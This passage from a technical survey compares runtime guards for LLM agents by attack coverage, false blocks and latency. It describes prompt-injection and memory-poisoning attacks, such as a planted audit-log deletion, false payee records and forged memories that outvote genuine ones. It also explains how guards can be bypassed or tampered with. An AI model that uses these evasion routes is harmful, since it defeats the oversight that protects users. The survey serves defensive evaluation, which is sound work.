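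They compared Sapien with no policy and with an allowlist of tool names that a model writes for each task. Toolathlon, their second benchmark, has 108 long tasks and more than 600 tools. The table shows the share of attacks that each policy ruled out.

| Test | Attacks per model | No policy | Per-task allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 0% | 83–87% | 93–95% |
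| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Part of Toolathlon, four models | 40 | 0% | 23–35% | 63–85% |

The allowlist did well on AgentDojo because many of the benchmark's attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. On Toolathlon, Tiffany and colleagues wrote attacks that misuse the task's own tools and data, so restricting the choice of tools helped much less. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on meaning. For example, a policy can fix the recipient of a report but can't ensure that the report is true.

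These figures are not comparable with ordinary attack success rates, because a real model resists some attacks. They are also not a guarantee. When simple checks didn't settle a case, another AI agent searched for a way through the policy and people judged the cases that remained, and either could have missed an attack.

Sapien slightly reduced task completion on AgentDojo, where agents finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than with no policy. Some failures occurred because the policy writer had guessed wrongly about unseen data. For example, one rule required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". Only 17 of the 54 calls that Sapien blocked on AgentDojo led to a call that it allowed.

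Its main drawback is the time it adds. The fixed checks take less than a millisecond per step, but writing the policy takes 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model. Whole tasks took 66 to 144 seconds on average, compared with 12 to 62 with no policy. On Toolathlon, writing the policy took 148 seconds, but the tasks are longer, so the relative increase was smaller, from an average of 548 seconds to 679. With the allowlist, tasks averaged 577 seconds. Someone waiting for a refund would probably notice an extra minute, but it would matter little in an overnight job.

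### Refusals caused by missing records

Rules that depend on earlier events need a record of those events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that record is missing. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as a payment, a deletion or an external data transfer. They applied these rules offline to recorded AgentDojo runs.

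The rules fired on 70.1% of successful attacks, but also on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In banking, they fired on 79.2% of harmless runs because AgentDojo's records contain no approvals. A rule that requires approval before a payment fires on every payment, and many ordinary banking tasks involve payments.

The 29.3% comes from a gate enforcing a sensible rule without the information the rule needs, so it is not a general false-block rate for rules about history. A live guard might also have asked for approval and then let the payment through. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using rules this broad to select runs for human review, not to block calls.

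A record that an attacker can write to causes the opposite problem. In the same study, a simple check on where a payee came from lost 94% to 99% of its detections after an attacker planted one line in the data. Requiring the value to come from the specific lookup that should supply it fixed this without adding false alarms.

### Refusals caused by changed data

Data can also change between the agent's lookup and its action. While an agent prepares a refund, a colleague might add a note to the order or issue the same refund. The note makes no difference, but the agent should stop if the colleague has already issued the refund. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared guards that make a final check as the action takes effect, using 16 technical operations on a real database, such as restarting a job or granting someone access.

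| The guard blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| The record the agent read has changed | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| The conditions for the action no longer hold | 0% | 0.19 ms |

All three guards stopped every unsafe action in the main tests, so rechecking the conditions was clearly better there. But the guard that does this checks only conditions somebody has written down. In five extra tests, the danger lay outside those conditions, for example when an approval expired after the agent had read it. That guard let all five unsafe actions through, while the other two stopped three of them. A developer who isn't sure the list of conditions is complete may prefer to accept some false blocks.

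The guard must also keep its own record of which version of the data the agent read. When Zheng and colleagues let the model supply the version number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. Some models wrote the wrong number, which sometimes matched the new version by accident.

The wording of a refusal affected how often agents retried the unsafe action. They retried after 48.2% of blocks when the message contained only a notice that the version had changed and the agent saw a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried after 1.6% of blocks when the message included the failed condition and the current value.

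## Aegis and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit: the time added to each call

An agent has to wait for a guard's decision on each tool call, even when the guard allows it. Aegis and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit both apply fixed rules to each call without using a model, and their developers have published timings. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while Microsoft's full set of checks added 0.069 milliseconds. The timings cover different work, so they don't show which guard decides faster.

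Either delay is tiny if the model takes a second to choose each call. A guard that makes its own one-second model call would double that time. The measurements also exclude refusals, approvals and policy writing, which can take far longer than the checks.

### How Aegis checks a tool call

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source firewall for tool calls. A small library patches the software that connects an agent to its model and supports 14 agent frameworks. When the model outputs a tool call, the library pauses the agent and sends the call over HTTP to a separate program called the gateway.

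Suppose an agent has to summarise customer feedback from a database. Hostile text in the feedback leads the model to propose a query that contains a second command, which would delete the audit log. The gateway handles it as follows:

1. It extracts every piece of text from the call's arguments, including text inside nested lists and records, down to 32 levels. If it reaches that depth or a limit of 10,000 pieces, it flags the call as suspicious. An attacker therefore can't hide a command just by burying it deeper.
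2. It compares the text with 22 patterns for seven kinds of risk, such as dangerous shell commands, sensitive files and leaked personal data. Here, a pattern for stacked database commands matches. The text counts for more than the tool's name, so a dangerous call can't pass just because the tool has an innocent name.
3. It checks the arguments against the developer's policies. Each policy is a JSON Schema, a standard description of what a piece of JSON data may contain. The gateway compiles each schema once and reuses the result, which saves work on later calls.
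4. It blocks the call if it breaks a policy. If the call breaks no policy but carries a high risk, the gateway holds it for a person to approve. Otherwise the call goes ahead.
5. It records the decision in a hash-chained log, much as LoopHarness does, with a digital signature on each record.

The gateway would block this query if the database had a read-only policy, and would otherwise hold it for approval. The agent makes no tool or model calls while it waits, and the library checks for the reviewer's decision every two seconds for up to five minutes.

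The invoice assistant's payment to the false account would probably match none of the 22 patterns. To stop it, a developer would need a schema that lists the permitted accounts. Aegis also can't check a call that bypasses the patched library, such as a direct request to a web service from a script the agent runs.

### What 48 attacks and 500 harmless calls show

Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks, and it blocked them all. The attacks included 11 database attacks, 11 prompt injections, eight shell attacks, seven path traversals, six attempts to open sensitive files, three deeply nested commands and two attempts to send data out.

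All of these attacks use known techniques, and most of the test categories match a category of patterns in Aegis, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the patterns work as intended. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of real ones, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. The nested commands are a better test of the design. Aegis found the hidden text at depths of 9 and 20, and at a depth of 50 it reached its limit and flagged the call.

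Aegis also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries that used "or" to combine conditions, which resembles a common form of attack. Yuan and colleagues suggest fixing this with an exception for the particular tool.

At a false alarm rate of 1.2%, an agent that makes 50 harmless calls has about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. The real figure depends heavily on the work. An agent that queries databases all day could have many more false alarms, and one that never does might have almost none.

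### How Microsoft's toolkit works

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced seven open-source packages on 2 April. The central one, Agent OS, is a policy engine that checks each action before it runs. Developers write its rules in YAML or in the policy languages Rego and Cedar. Other packages give each agent an identity, a trust score from 0 to 1,000 and a privilege level, called a ring.

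Microsoft built the toolkit partly because of a test in which rules were written only in the prompt. It used 60 prompts, 45 of them hostile, and measured a policy violation rate of 26.67%. Besides checking calls, the toolkit can scan tool descriptions for hidden instructions and inspect what the tools return.

The rules apply to one action at a time. In an example from Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the policy allows an agent to read a customer database and to post on Slack. The agent could post the customer list in a public channel without breaking a rule. Sapien's rules about sequences of actions address this kind of problem, and Microsoft plans something similar.

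If a developer forgets to load any policies, the Agent Governance Toolkit's engine allows every action while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict, deny-by-default mode for production.

Microsoft claims in its launch announcement that the toolkit addresses all ten of OWASP's agent risks with fixed checks that take less than a millisecond. But the defence listed there for memory poisoning is a "Cross-Model Verification Kernel" with majority voting. Judging by that description, the kernel needs answers from several models, which would take far longer than a millisecond. Microsoft's published benchmark includes no timing for the kernel.

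### Microsoft's benchmark

Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (4 April 2026) reports tests on a Windows 11 computer with a 13th-generation Intel Core i7 processor and Python 3.12.8. It gives no version number for the toolkit, which was then in public preview. Microsoft has since added the Agent Control Specification, a module that defines when and how an agent's policies apply, so the current code may run at a different speed.

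Each test discarded 100 warm-up runs and then timed at least 1,000 more.

| What the test ran | p50 | p99 |
|---|---|---|
| An action with no checks | 0.0005 ms | 0.0007 ms |
| The action with policy rules | 0.0086 ms | 0.0321 ms |
| The action with rules, trust check, ring check and audit log | 0.0690 ms | 0.4160 ms |

The tamper-evident audit log takes 0.047 milliseconds, or 68% of the full median, because every entry requires new hashes. The policy rules, which make the decision, take only 9%. Replacing the log with a plain list would cut the total to about 0.02 milliseconds but make later edits harder to detect.

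The launch announcement gives a p99 latency below 0.1 milliseconds. That is true of the policy rules but not of the full stack, whose p99 is four times as high. Microsoft's list of limitations also gives 0.1 milliseconds as the full overhead for one agent in one process, which fits the full stack's median but not its slow calls. When agents on different machines exchange messages, Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds per interaction because of digital signatures, initial handshakes and network delays.

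Microsoft's figures come from its own microbenchmarks, which repeatedly time small pieces of code with no network or disk access. Aegis's developers also produced their own figures, timing 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, but they do not specify the hardware or the version. Their text gives a p99 latency of 23.1 milliseconds, while their chart of the same test is labeled 20.8.

### Why published timings differ

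The most obvious difference is that Microsoft's checks are function calls inside the agent's own process, while Aegis sends each call to another program and waits for a reply. Running in the same process is fast but weakens the protection. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that a compromised agent, or any code with access to the same Python interpreter, could change the toolkit's rules or skip its checks. The toolkit therefore doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that the programs under control can't tamper with the monitor. This weakness matters most when the agent can run its own code.

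A policy check in a separate process can still be fast. AI Agent Assembly's *PolicyService CheckAction RPC* reports a mean of 0.082 milliseconds per check over a connection that stays open between calls. Contacting another program therefore can't fully explain Aegis's 8.3 milliseconds. Aegis also has to unpack and search the arguments, and its developers don't report how long each stage takes.

Load also affects timings, and a test that sends one call at a time can't measure delays caused by other agents' requests. When AI Agent Assembly sent its service 1,000 requests a second for a minute, the median request took 0.144 milliseconds and the p99 was 0.803 milliseconds. The slowest of the 60,000 requests took 10.9 milliseconds, about 76 times the median.

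Longer policies take more time to check, but the added time is small for policies of up to 100 rules. Microsoft's policy engine took a median of 0.0054 milliseconds with one rule and 0.0193 with 100. Argument size made little difference to AI Agent Assembly's service, which took 0.078 milliseconds for a minimal request and 0.082 for one with about a kilobyte of arguments. A guard that searches all the text for patterns would probably slow down more as the text gets longer.

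Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026), in *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, timed each component of their agent system separately, running it 10,000 times with a stand-in for the language model. The baseline with no component averaged 0.012 milliseconds. A memory guard that looks for private data and redacts it averaged 0.241 milliseconds, mostly because of its pattern search.

Another component, which repairs failed tool calls, took 0.109 milliseconds when there was nothing to repair and 0.256 milliseconds when there was. The second figure covers only the code around the repair. In real use, a repair also requires a call to a language model, which would take most of the time.

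The opposite approach is to time whole tasks with and without the guard, including model calls, retries and everything else. *AgentBouncer* reports that its guard raised the average time for a software task from 60 seconds to 108. With 7.8 model decisions per task, that is about six extra seconds per decision. Whole-task times are more useful to someone choosing a guard, but they are harder to compare across studies because they vary with the agent's model and the tasks.

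### Guards that need a model

StepGuard uses a language model to judge each tool call before it runs. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo each check took 600 milliseconds and each task needed 4.22 checks, for a total of 2.53 seconds per task. Two rival guards took about 900 milliseconds per check. StepGuard cut attack success from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as without it.

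Those 2.53 seconds were 7% of the total task time, because the tasks took about 35 seconds on average. With a faster agent, the same delay would be a larger share of the total. In the tests for *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), the guard took 1.57 seconds per step and the agent took 3.75, so the guard added about 42% to the agent's time.

*SARC* (2026) argues against checks that call another language model while the agent runs. Such a call can double the delay at each step, and its answers are as unpredictable as those of the model being checked. *SARC* recommends using a fixed rule or a trained classifier instead. The guard in *AgentRedBench* (2026) is a trained classifier with 142 million parameters. It scans each tool result in a median of 39 milliseconds on one CPU core.

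Some rule-based guards are slow because they use a model for part of the work. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared several guards for agents that control robots, timing only the guards. AgentSpec, which only matches text and states, took practically no time per task. RoboSafe, also classed as rule-based, took 22.81 seconds per task because a model reasons about every action.

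A guard can also use a model only for the cases that its rules can't settle. The model in *Agent-Sentry* takes 1.2 seconds per decision, so checking every action in a two-action run would take 2.4 seconds. A faster classifier settles most cases first and leaves only 3.1% of decisions to the model, which reduces the average to 0.073 seconds per run. The delay would be uneven, with almost none in about 94% of runs and at least a second in the others.

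Another way to save time is to call the model once and reuse the result. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a guard that translates written rules into formal checks. Each run took 4.38 seconds, and 92.5% of that was a single model call for the translation. If a developer saved the translated rules, only a 0.27-second check would remain.

The table compares the main timings for a single check.

| Guard | What the timer covered | Typical time | Slow calls |
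|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, policy rules only | Function call in the same process | 0.009 ms (median) | 0.032 ms (p99) |
| Containment Gap validator | The check alone | 0.016 ms (mean) | – |
| Microsoft, full stack | Same process, including the audit log | 0.069 ms (median) | 0.416 ms (p99) |
| Containment Gap gate | The check alone | 0.129 ms (mean) | – |
| AI Agent Assembly, under load | Request to a separate service | 0.144 ms (median) | 0.803 ms (p99) |
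| Sidik and colleagues' memory guard | Component alone, nothing to redact | 0.241 ms (mean) | 0.352 ms (p99) |
| Aegis | Extraction, HTTP request, scan and policies | 8.3 ms (median) | 23.1 ms (p99) |
| AgentRedBench classifier | Scan of one tool result | 39 ms (median) | 72 ms (p95) |
| StepGuard | Language model call | 600 ms | – |

The classifier's figure for slow calls is a p95, not a p99, so its slowest calls probably took longer than the table suggests.

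### A time budget for one task

Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls and 20 memory writes, and the model needs one second for each tool call. That gives 50 seconds of model time, without counting the tools themselves. A guard adds

T = 50g + 20v,

where g is the time for each tool check and v the time for each memory check. For the Containment Gap guards, whose timings come from the benefits-agent experiment, this is 50 × 0.129 + 20 × 0.016 ≈ 7 milliseconds. The other guards in the table below check only tool calls or their results, so v is zero.

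| Guard | Time added to the task | Share of model time |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, full stack | 3.5 ms | 0.007% |
| Containment Gap, both guards | 7 ms | 0.014% |
| Aegis | 415 ms | 0.8% |
| AgentRedBench classifier | 2 s | 4% |
| StepGuard | 30 s | 60% |
| A guard with its own one-second model call | 50 s | 100% |

Nobody would notice the difference between 3.5 and 7 milliseconds, and even Aegis adds less than half a second. Speed is therefore a poor reason to choose one of the first three guards over another. Which rules they can express and how hard they are to bypass matter much more.

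Totals based on medians are slightly too low, because a few slow calls raise the mean. For example, Microsoft's full stack handled 11,227 actions a second, which implies a mean of 0.089 milliseconds per action. With that mean, the total would be 4.5 milliseconds.

If slow calls occur independently, the chance that at least one of 50 calls in a task exceeds the p99 latency is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. This hardly matters for a single agent. Even if all 50 calls took as long as the p99, Aegis would add about 1.2 seconds in total and Microsoft's stack 21 milliseconds. Slow calls could matter more when many agents share one gateway, because their requests may queue behind one another. Slow calls would then tend to cluster, and the formula would no longer apply.

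A shared gateway may also need to limit requests. Aegis allows each agent 100 requests a minute. The agent in this budget makes at most 60, but an agent that proposes several tool calls at once could reach the limit during ordinary work.

### Costs that the timer misses

Refusals lead to extra model calls. MemLineage averaged 5.17 denied calls per run with strip-and-retry. If each one took a second of model time, together they would take about 12 times as long as all 50 Aegis checks.

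Waiting for a person to approve a call can take even longer. At a false alarm rate of 1.2%, Aegis would wrongly flag an average of 0.6 calls in a 50-call task. If it held each one for approval and the reviewer took 30 seconds, the average delay would be 18 seconds per task. The library's two-second polling would add about a second to each approval. If nobody is available at night, the agent could wait the full five minutes.

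A slower guard can therefore save time if it makes the reviewer's job easier. In the *SAFETY SENTRY* comparison, Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, took 0.15 seconds per step but output only "safe" or "unsafe". SAFETY SENTRY took 1.57 seconds and output a reason, plus a question for the user when needed. The decision is quicker overall if this extra information saves the reviewer more than 1.4 seconds.

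Somebody also has to write the policies. Microsoft supplies sample rules but tells developers to review and adapt them before production. An hour of that work equals the time Aegis's checks would add to about 8,700 of these 50-call tasks, or the time Microsoft's full stack would add to roughly a million.

Even a short rule needs careful testing. A sample policy in the Aegis paper is meant to make a database read-only by blocking any query that contains a word such as "UPDATE" or "DELETE" in capitals. It would also block a harmless query about a column called LAST_UPDATE, and it would miss commands written in lower case, which databases also accept. Aegis can use a language model to draft policies from plain English, but a person still has to find mistakes like these.

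Policies need upkeep as the agent's work changes. *Agent-Sentry* tested Progent with one fixed policy per agent, although Progent can also tailor its rules to each task. Progent allowed 93.7% of harmless runs on the benchmarks' original tasks but only 69.2% on a much wider set of requests. One email address was a genuine recipient in some tasks and an attacker's target in others, so leaving it off the allowlist blocked legitimate emails, while adding it let the attack through.

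## The Price of Safety study: what memory checks cost when there is no attack

Nearly everything an ordinary agent saves and recalls is harmless, but a memory guard has to check all of it. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the overhead of four guards on conversations that contained no attacks. Alone or together, the guards increased the agent's token use by between 0% and 4.5% and did not detectably reduce its accuracy. However, one guard withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, almost always without good reason.

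Other guards have much larger side effects. Bhowmik cites a prompt-injection detector whose false alarms cut GPT-4o's completion rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. A-MemGuard, a more elaborate memory guard, more than doubled token use in its developers' own test.

### Four guards on ordinary conversation

LoCoMo is a collection of ten long conversations, with questions about what the speakers said. Bhowmik used the first 150 turns of five conversations (750 turns in total) and 255 questions that an agent could fairly be asked after reading them. Of these, 200 were factual questions and 55 were about things the conversation did not support, so the right response to those was to decline.

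The agent read each conversation one turn at a time and used Mem0 to extract memories. For each question, it retrieved the ten most similar memories and used them to answer. Bhowmik tested the agent with no guard, with each guard alone and with all four together, running every setup three times. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, extracted the memories, answered the questions and made any judgements the guards needed.

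Three of the guards act before the agent extracts memories from a turn, and the fourth acts when it reads memory:

1. Sanitisation compares each turn with eight patterns for injection phrases and blocks any match.
2. Provenance checking blocks any turn that did not come from the user.
3. Anomaly detection sends each turn, on its own, to the model, and blocks the turn if the model labels it suspicious.
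4. The reranker sends each retrieved memory separately to the model, with a warning that some memories may be planted, and leaves out those the model distrusts. The model sees neither the question nor the turn the memory came from.

### Token overhead and false quarantine rate

Let D be the number of tokens a guard's own model calls use, and B the number the unguarded agent uses to extract memories and answer questions. Then

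token overhead = D / B.

A quarantine is a decision to block a turn or withhold a memory. With no attacks in the data, every quarantine is a false alarm, so

false quarantine rate = quarantines / items judged.

| Guard | Token overhead | False quarantine rate | Questions that lost a memory | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | 0% | 0% | – | +0.7 |
| Provenance checking | 0% | 0% | – | +0.8 |
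| Anomaly detection | 1.5% | 0.4% | – | +4.7 |
| Reranker | 3.0% | 2.2% | 14.9% | +0.6 |
| All four | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories | 8.0% | +4.7 |

The overheads are low partly because this agent uses many tokens itself. In each run, the agent made about 1,000 model calls, while the reranker made 2,550 but added only 3% to token use. The agent's average call therefore used about 85 times as many tokens as a reranker call. With a memory system that used fewer tokens, the same checks would be a larger share of the total.

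Token counts are also a poor measure of delay, which Bhowmik did not report because the model provider's rate limits would have inflated it. The reranker makes ten calls before each answer, which could delay the answer by a few seconds if they ran one after another.

Anomaly detection blocked the same three turns in every run. If turns are independent, three blocks in 750 turns are consistent with a true false-positive rate between about 0.1% and 1.2%. At the measured rate, an agent that processes 50 harmless turns a day would have one blocked about every five days.

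### How a 2.2% drop rate reached 14.9% of questions

The reranker checks ten memories per question, so each question has ten chances to lose one. If drops were independent, about 20% of questions would lose at least one memory. The actual share was lower, at about 114 of the 765 answers (15%), because the 169 drops clustered in the same questions.

Its mistakes also recur because the verdict doesn't depend on the question, so a memory that the model rejects once is likely to be dropped again the next time the agent retrieves it. Each dropped memory was dropped 2.4 times on average. For example, if the model rejected the invoice assistant's genuine note of a supplier's account number, the assistant might lack that note whenever the supplier's invoices came up.

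An outside annotator examined 50 of the drops without knowing how the agent had answered, and Bhowmik judged four that the annotator was unsure about. Only two of the 50 were justified by the memory's content, and both were among those four. Of the other 48 drops, 26 removed a memory relevant to the question. Only three of those 26 cases involved a question that the agent answered correctly without the guard and incorrectly with it.

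This explains how the reranker could withhold so much without measurably reducing accuracy. A withheld memory might matter more to an agent that takes actions. If the memory contains a spending limit, the agent could complete the task but exceed the limit.

### Guards that never fired

Sanitisation blocked none of the 750 turns, so at 95% confidence its false quarantine rate is below about 0.4% for similar conversations. People chatting about their lives rarely use injection phrases, so the rate could be higher in other uses.

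The zero for provenance checking is much less informative. LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from, so the guard treated every turn as the user's and could not have blocked any. In the invoice assistant, the same rule would block every email, including genuine invoices, much like the "user prompt only" defence in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

### Accuracy and the change of model

Bhowmik compared accuracy on the 200 factual questions, counting an answer as correct if at least two of the three runs got it right. The 95% intervals extended between 2.4 and 4.6 points on either side of the estimates. For the reranker, the interval ran from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8, so a real loss of one or two points could easily have gone undetected.

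The 4.7-point gain with anomaly detection probably doesn't mean that the guard improves accuracy. Blocking one turn changes what Mem0 extracts from later turns, so the guarded and unguarded agents end up with different memories. Their memories can also differ by chance. In one conversation, accuracy rose by 9.1 points with provenance checking, even though it had blocked nothing.

An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker cost 4.4 points. In that version, GPT-4o-mini had judged the memories and answered the questions in the reranker test, while Gemini had answered in the unguarded one. Bhowmik then had GPT-4o-mini answer from the same stored memories with no guard:

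| Change | Effect on accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini to GPT-4o-mini, no guard | −2.9 points | −6.9 to +0.8 |
| Adding the reranker, both on GPT-4o-mini | −1.5 points | −5.0 to +2.0 |
| Both changes, as first reported | −4.4 points | −9.0 to −0.05 |

About two-thirds of the reported overhead therefore came from the change of model. The exact share is uncertain because both intervals include zero, but the original comparison could not isolate the guard's effect.

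A false positive rate measured on one model may not hold on another. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that no earlier defence guarantees a limit on false positives that still holds when the model changes.

Bhowmik also found that when a model call kept failing, the earlier code treated the turn as benign or the memory as trusted. The corrected code stops the run instead. In deployment, a guard with the earlier behavior would stop protecting the agent whenever its model was unavailable, possibly without anyone noticing.

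### A-MemGuard: comparing what memories lead to

Bhowmik's experiment contains no attacks, so it gives the price of these guards without showing what they protect against. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, tested a more demanding use of a model. Their guard doesn't judge whether a memory looks suspicious. It compares the conclusions that different memories lead to:

1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the request, four by default.
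2. For each memory, a model works out what to do if it relied on that memory, and condenses the reasoning into a short chain of steps.
3. A model reads all the chains and writes a consensus plan.
4. It compares each chain with that plan. A-MemGuard discards the memories whose chains don't fit.
5. It saves the rejected chains as "lessons". If the agent's final plan resembles one, the agent has to reconsider.

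Suppose the invoice assistant retrieves four notes about a supplier. Three lead to a payment to account 4471 and the fourth to account 9023. A-MemGuard discards the fourth because it disagrees with the others, even though nothing in its wording is suspicious. But if the supplier has changed banks, the guard has discarded the only up-to-date note.

With four memories, steps 2 to 4 add about nine model calls: four for the chains, one for the consensus and four for the comparisons. For an agent that handles health records, token use rose from about 3,600 to 7,800, a 117% increase. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the judging model with a numerical measure of similarity between chains, but attacks still succeeded at least 72% of the time.

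The full version did much better. Without a guard, a known memory-poisoning attack always achieved its goal on the health-records agent. With A-MemGuard, it succeeded 6% to 36% of the time, depending on the model and the retrieval method. The improvement was smaller on a question-answering agent, where the attack's success rate fell from 28–54% to 18–43%. The cut of "over 95%" reported in the abstract fits the best results for keeping planted records out of retrieval, not the attack's final success rates.

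Wei and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as minimal, but changes in accuracy on ordinary tasks ranged from −11.7 to +14.1 points. Judging from its percentages, the health-records test appears to have had only 47 cases, so much of this variation could be noise. Bhowmik's results are a good reason not to treat such changes as losses or gains without repeated runs.

### When most of the retrieved memories are false

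A-MemGuard relies on most of an agent's memories being genuine. If three of the four retrieved memories are false, the genuine one becomes the outlier. The guard would discard it and save the reasoning based on it as a mistake to avoid.

Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, tested an attack that exploits this assumption. The attacker, who needs repeated write access to memory, plants false records that the agent has already made its safety checks, then adds more records to support them. On a health-records agent, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three models, whether or not A-MemGuard was on. However, Karamchandani and colleagues describe A-MemGuard as a filter on new entries, but the original checks retrieved entries, so their version may not match it exactly.

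The study's own guard uses fixed rules that take less than a millisecond per write. It stopped every attack on that agent and flagged none of 326 harmless records. In a preliminary test, however, it gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew its patterns and reworded the records.

Retrieving more memories makes it harder for a few false ones to form a majority. When Wei and colleagues raised the number from four to eight, attack success fell from 36% to 4% in one setup, but extra model calls would rise from about nine to 17. The consensus check also needs at least two memories to compare. *MemForm* (2026) adapted A-MemGuard for a different memory system and had to skip the check whenever there was only one record. If the false account number is the invoice assistant's only note about a supplier, this kind of guard can't help.

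### Screening at both write and read

In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested whether screening memories twice helps. They put 360 poisoned memories from Dash and colleagues' benchmark into a memory system and asked questions meant to trigger them. GPT-4o-mini screened memories before storage, after retrieval or at both points, following a written policy for each point. The table shows how often the poisoned memory did not affect the agent's answer.

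| Screening | All 360 attacks | Excluding 60 "skill" attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00% | 42.0% |
| At write | 85.00% | 88.3% |
| At read | 82.22% | 85.7% |
| At both | 88.61% | 92.7% |

The second column leaves out attacks that plant a reusable skill. The benchmark had no questions for these attacks, so Goel and colleagues wrote some that repeated the planted text. The agent could therefore follow the text from the question even if the screen had removed it from memory.

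Either screen alone gave most of the protection of using both. Of the other 300 attacks, 174 worked with no screening, 35 with the write screen, 43 with the read screen and 22 with both. If the screens' mistakes were independent, only about nine attacks would have got past both. The mistakes may overlap partly because both screens use the same model.

These results are probably too favourable, because Goel and colleagues developed the policies using examples from the benchmark, and the policies name specific dangers such as disabling two-factor verification or forwarding project data. With both screens on, the agent resisted 98% of the attacks classed as false facts. Dash and colleagues tested detectors that had no such policies, and these missed more than half of the attacks without a visible pattern.

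The test also included no harmless memories, so a screen that rejected everything would have scored at least as well. Goel and colleagues did not count the tokens the screens used. In a separate experiment, the same screening model had to enforce rules such as "do not retain the user's health information", and it blocked 164 of 1,056 facts that the rules allowed (15.5%). It blocked facts about government IDs in 62 of 88 cases where the rule prohibited something else. The 15.5% rate is far above the 0.4% that Bhowmik measured for anomaly detection, but it is not a false-block rate for the poisoning screens. Nobody knows how many of the 360 attacks Bhowmik's anomaly detector would have stopped.

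### Choosing where to check

A write screen has access to the whole turn and the speaker's identity, and it normally checks each turn once. In Bhowmik's study it also needed fewer calls than a read screen, because the agent answered about one question for every three turns. With ten retrieved memories per question, a read screen needs fewer calls only if the agent answers less than one question for every ten turns.

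Wrongly blocking information at write is harder to undo than at read, because the agent never stores it. A memory withheld at read remains in the store, and a better guard could restore it later. But a poisoned memory also remains there, and *Before It Persists* warns that an agent may merge it into other memories. Its system, SAGE-Mem, stores new observations as evidence and promotes them to beliefs only if they have enough independent support and don't conflict with other information. The invoice assistant could then keep the emailed account number on file without treating it as the supplier's account.

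Read screening is still useful for memories that an agent stored before it had a guard, and for fragments that are harmful only when combined. Bhowmik suggests showing the reranker the question and the original turn, which might prevent many of its unjustified drops. This would use more tokens, and Bhowmik has not tested it.
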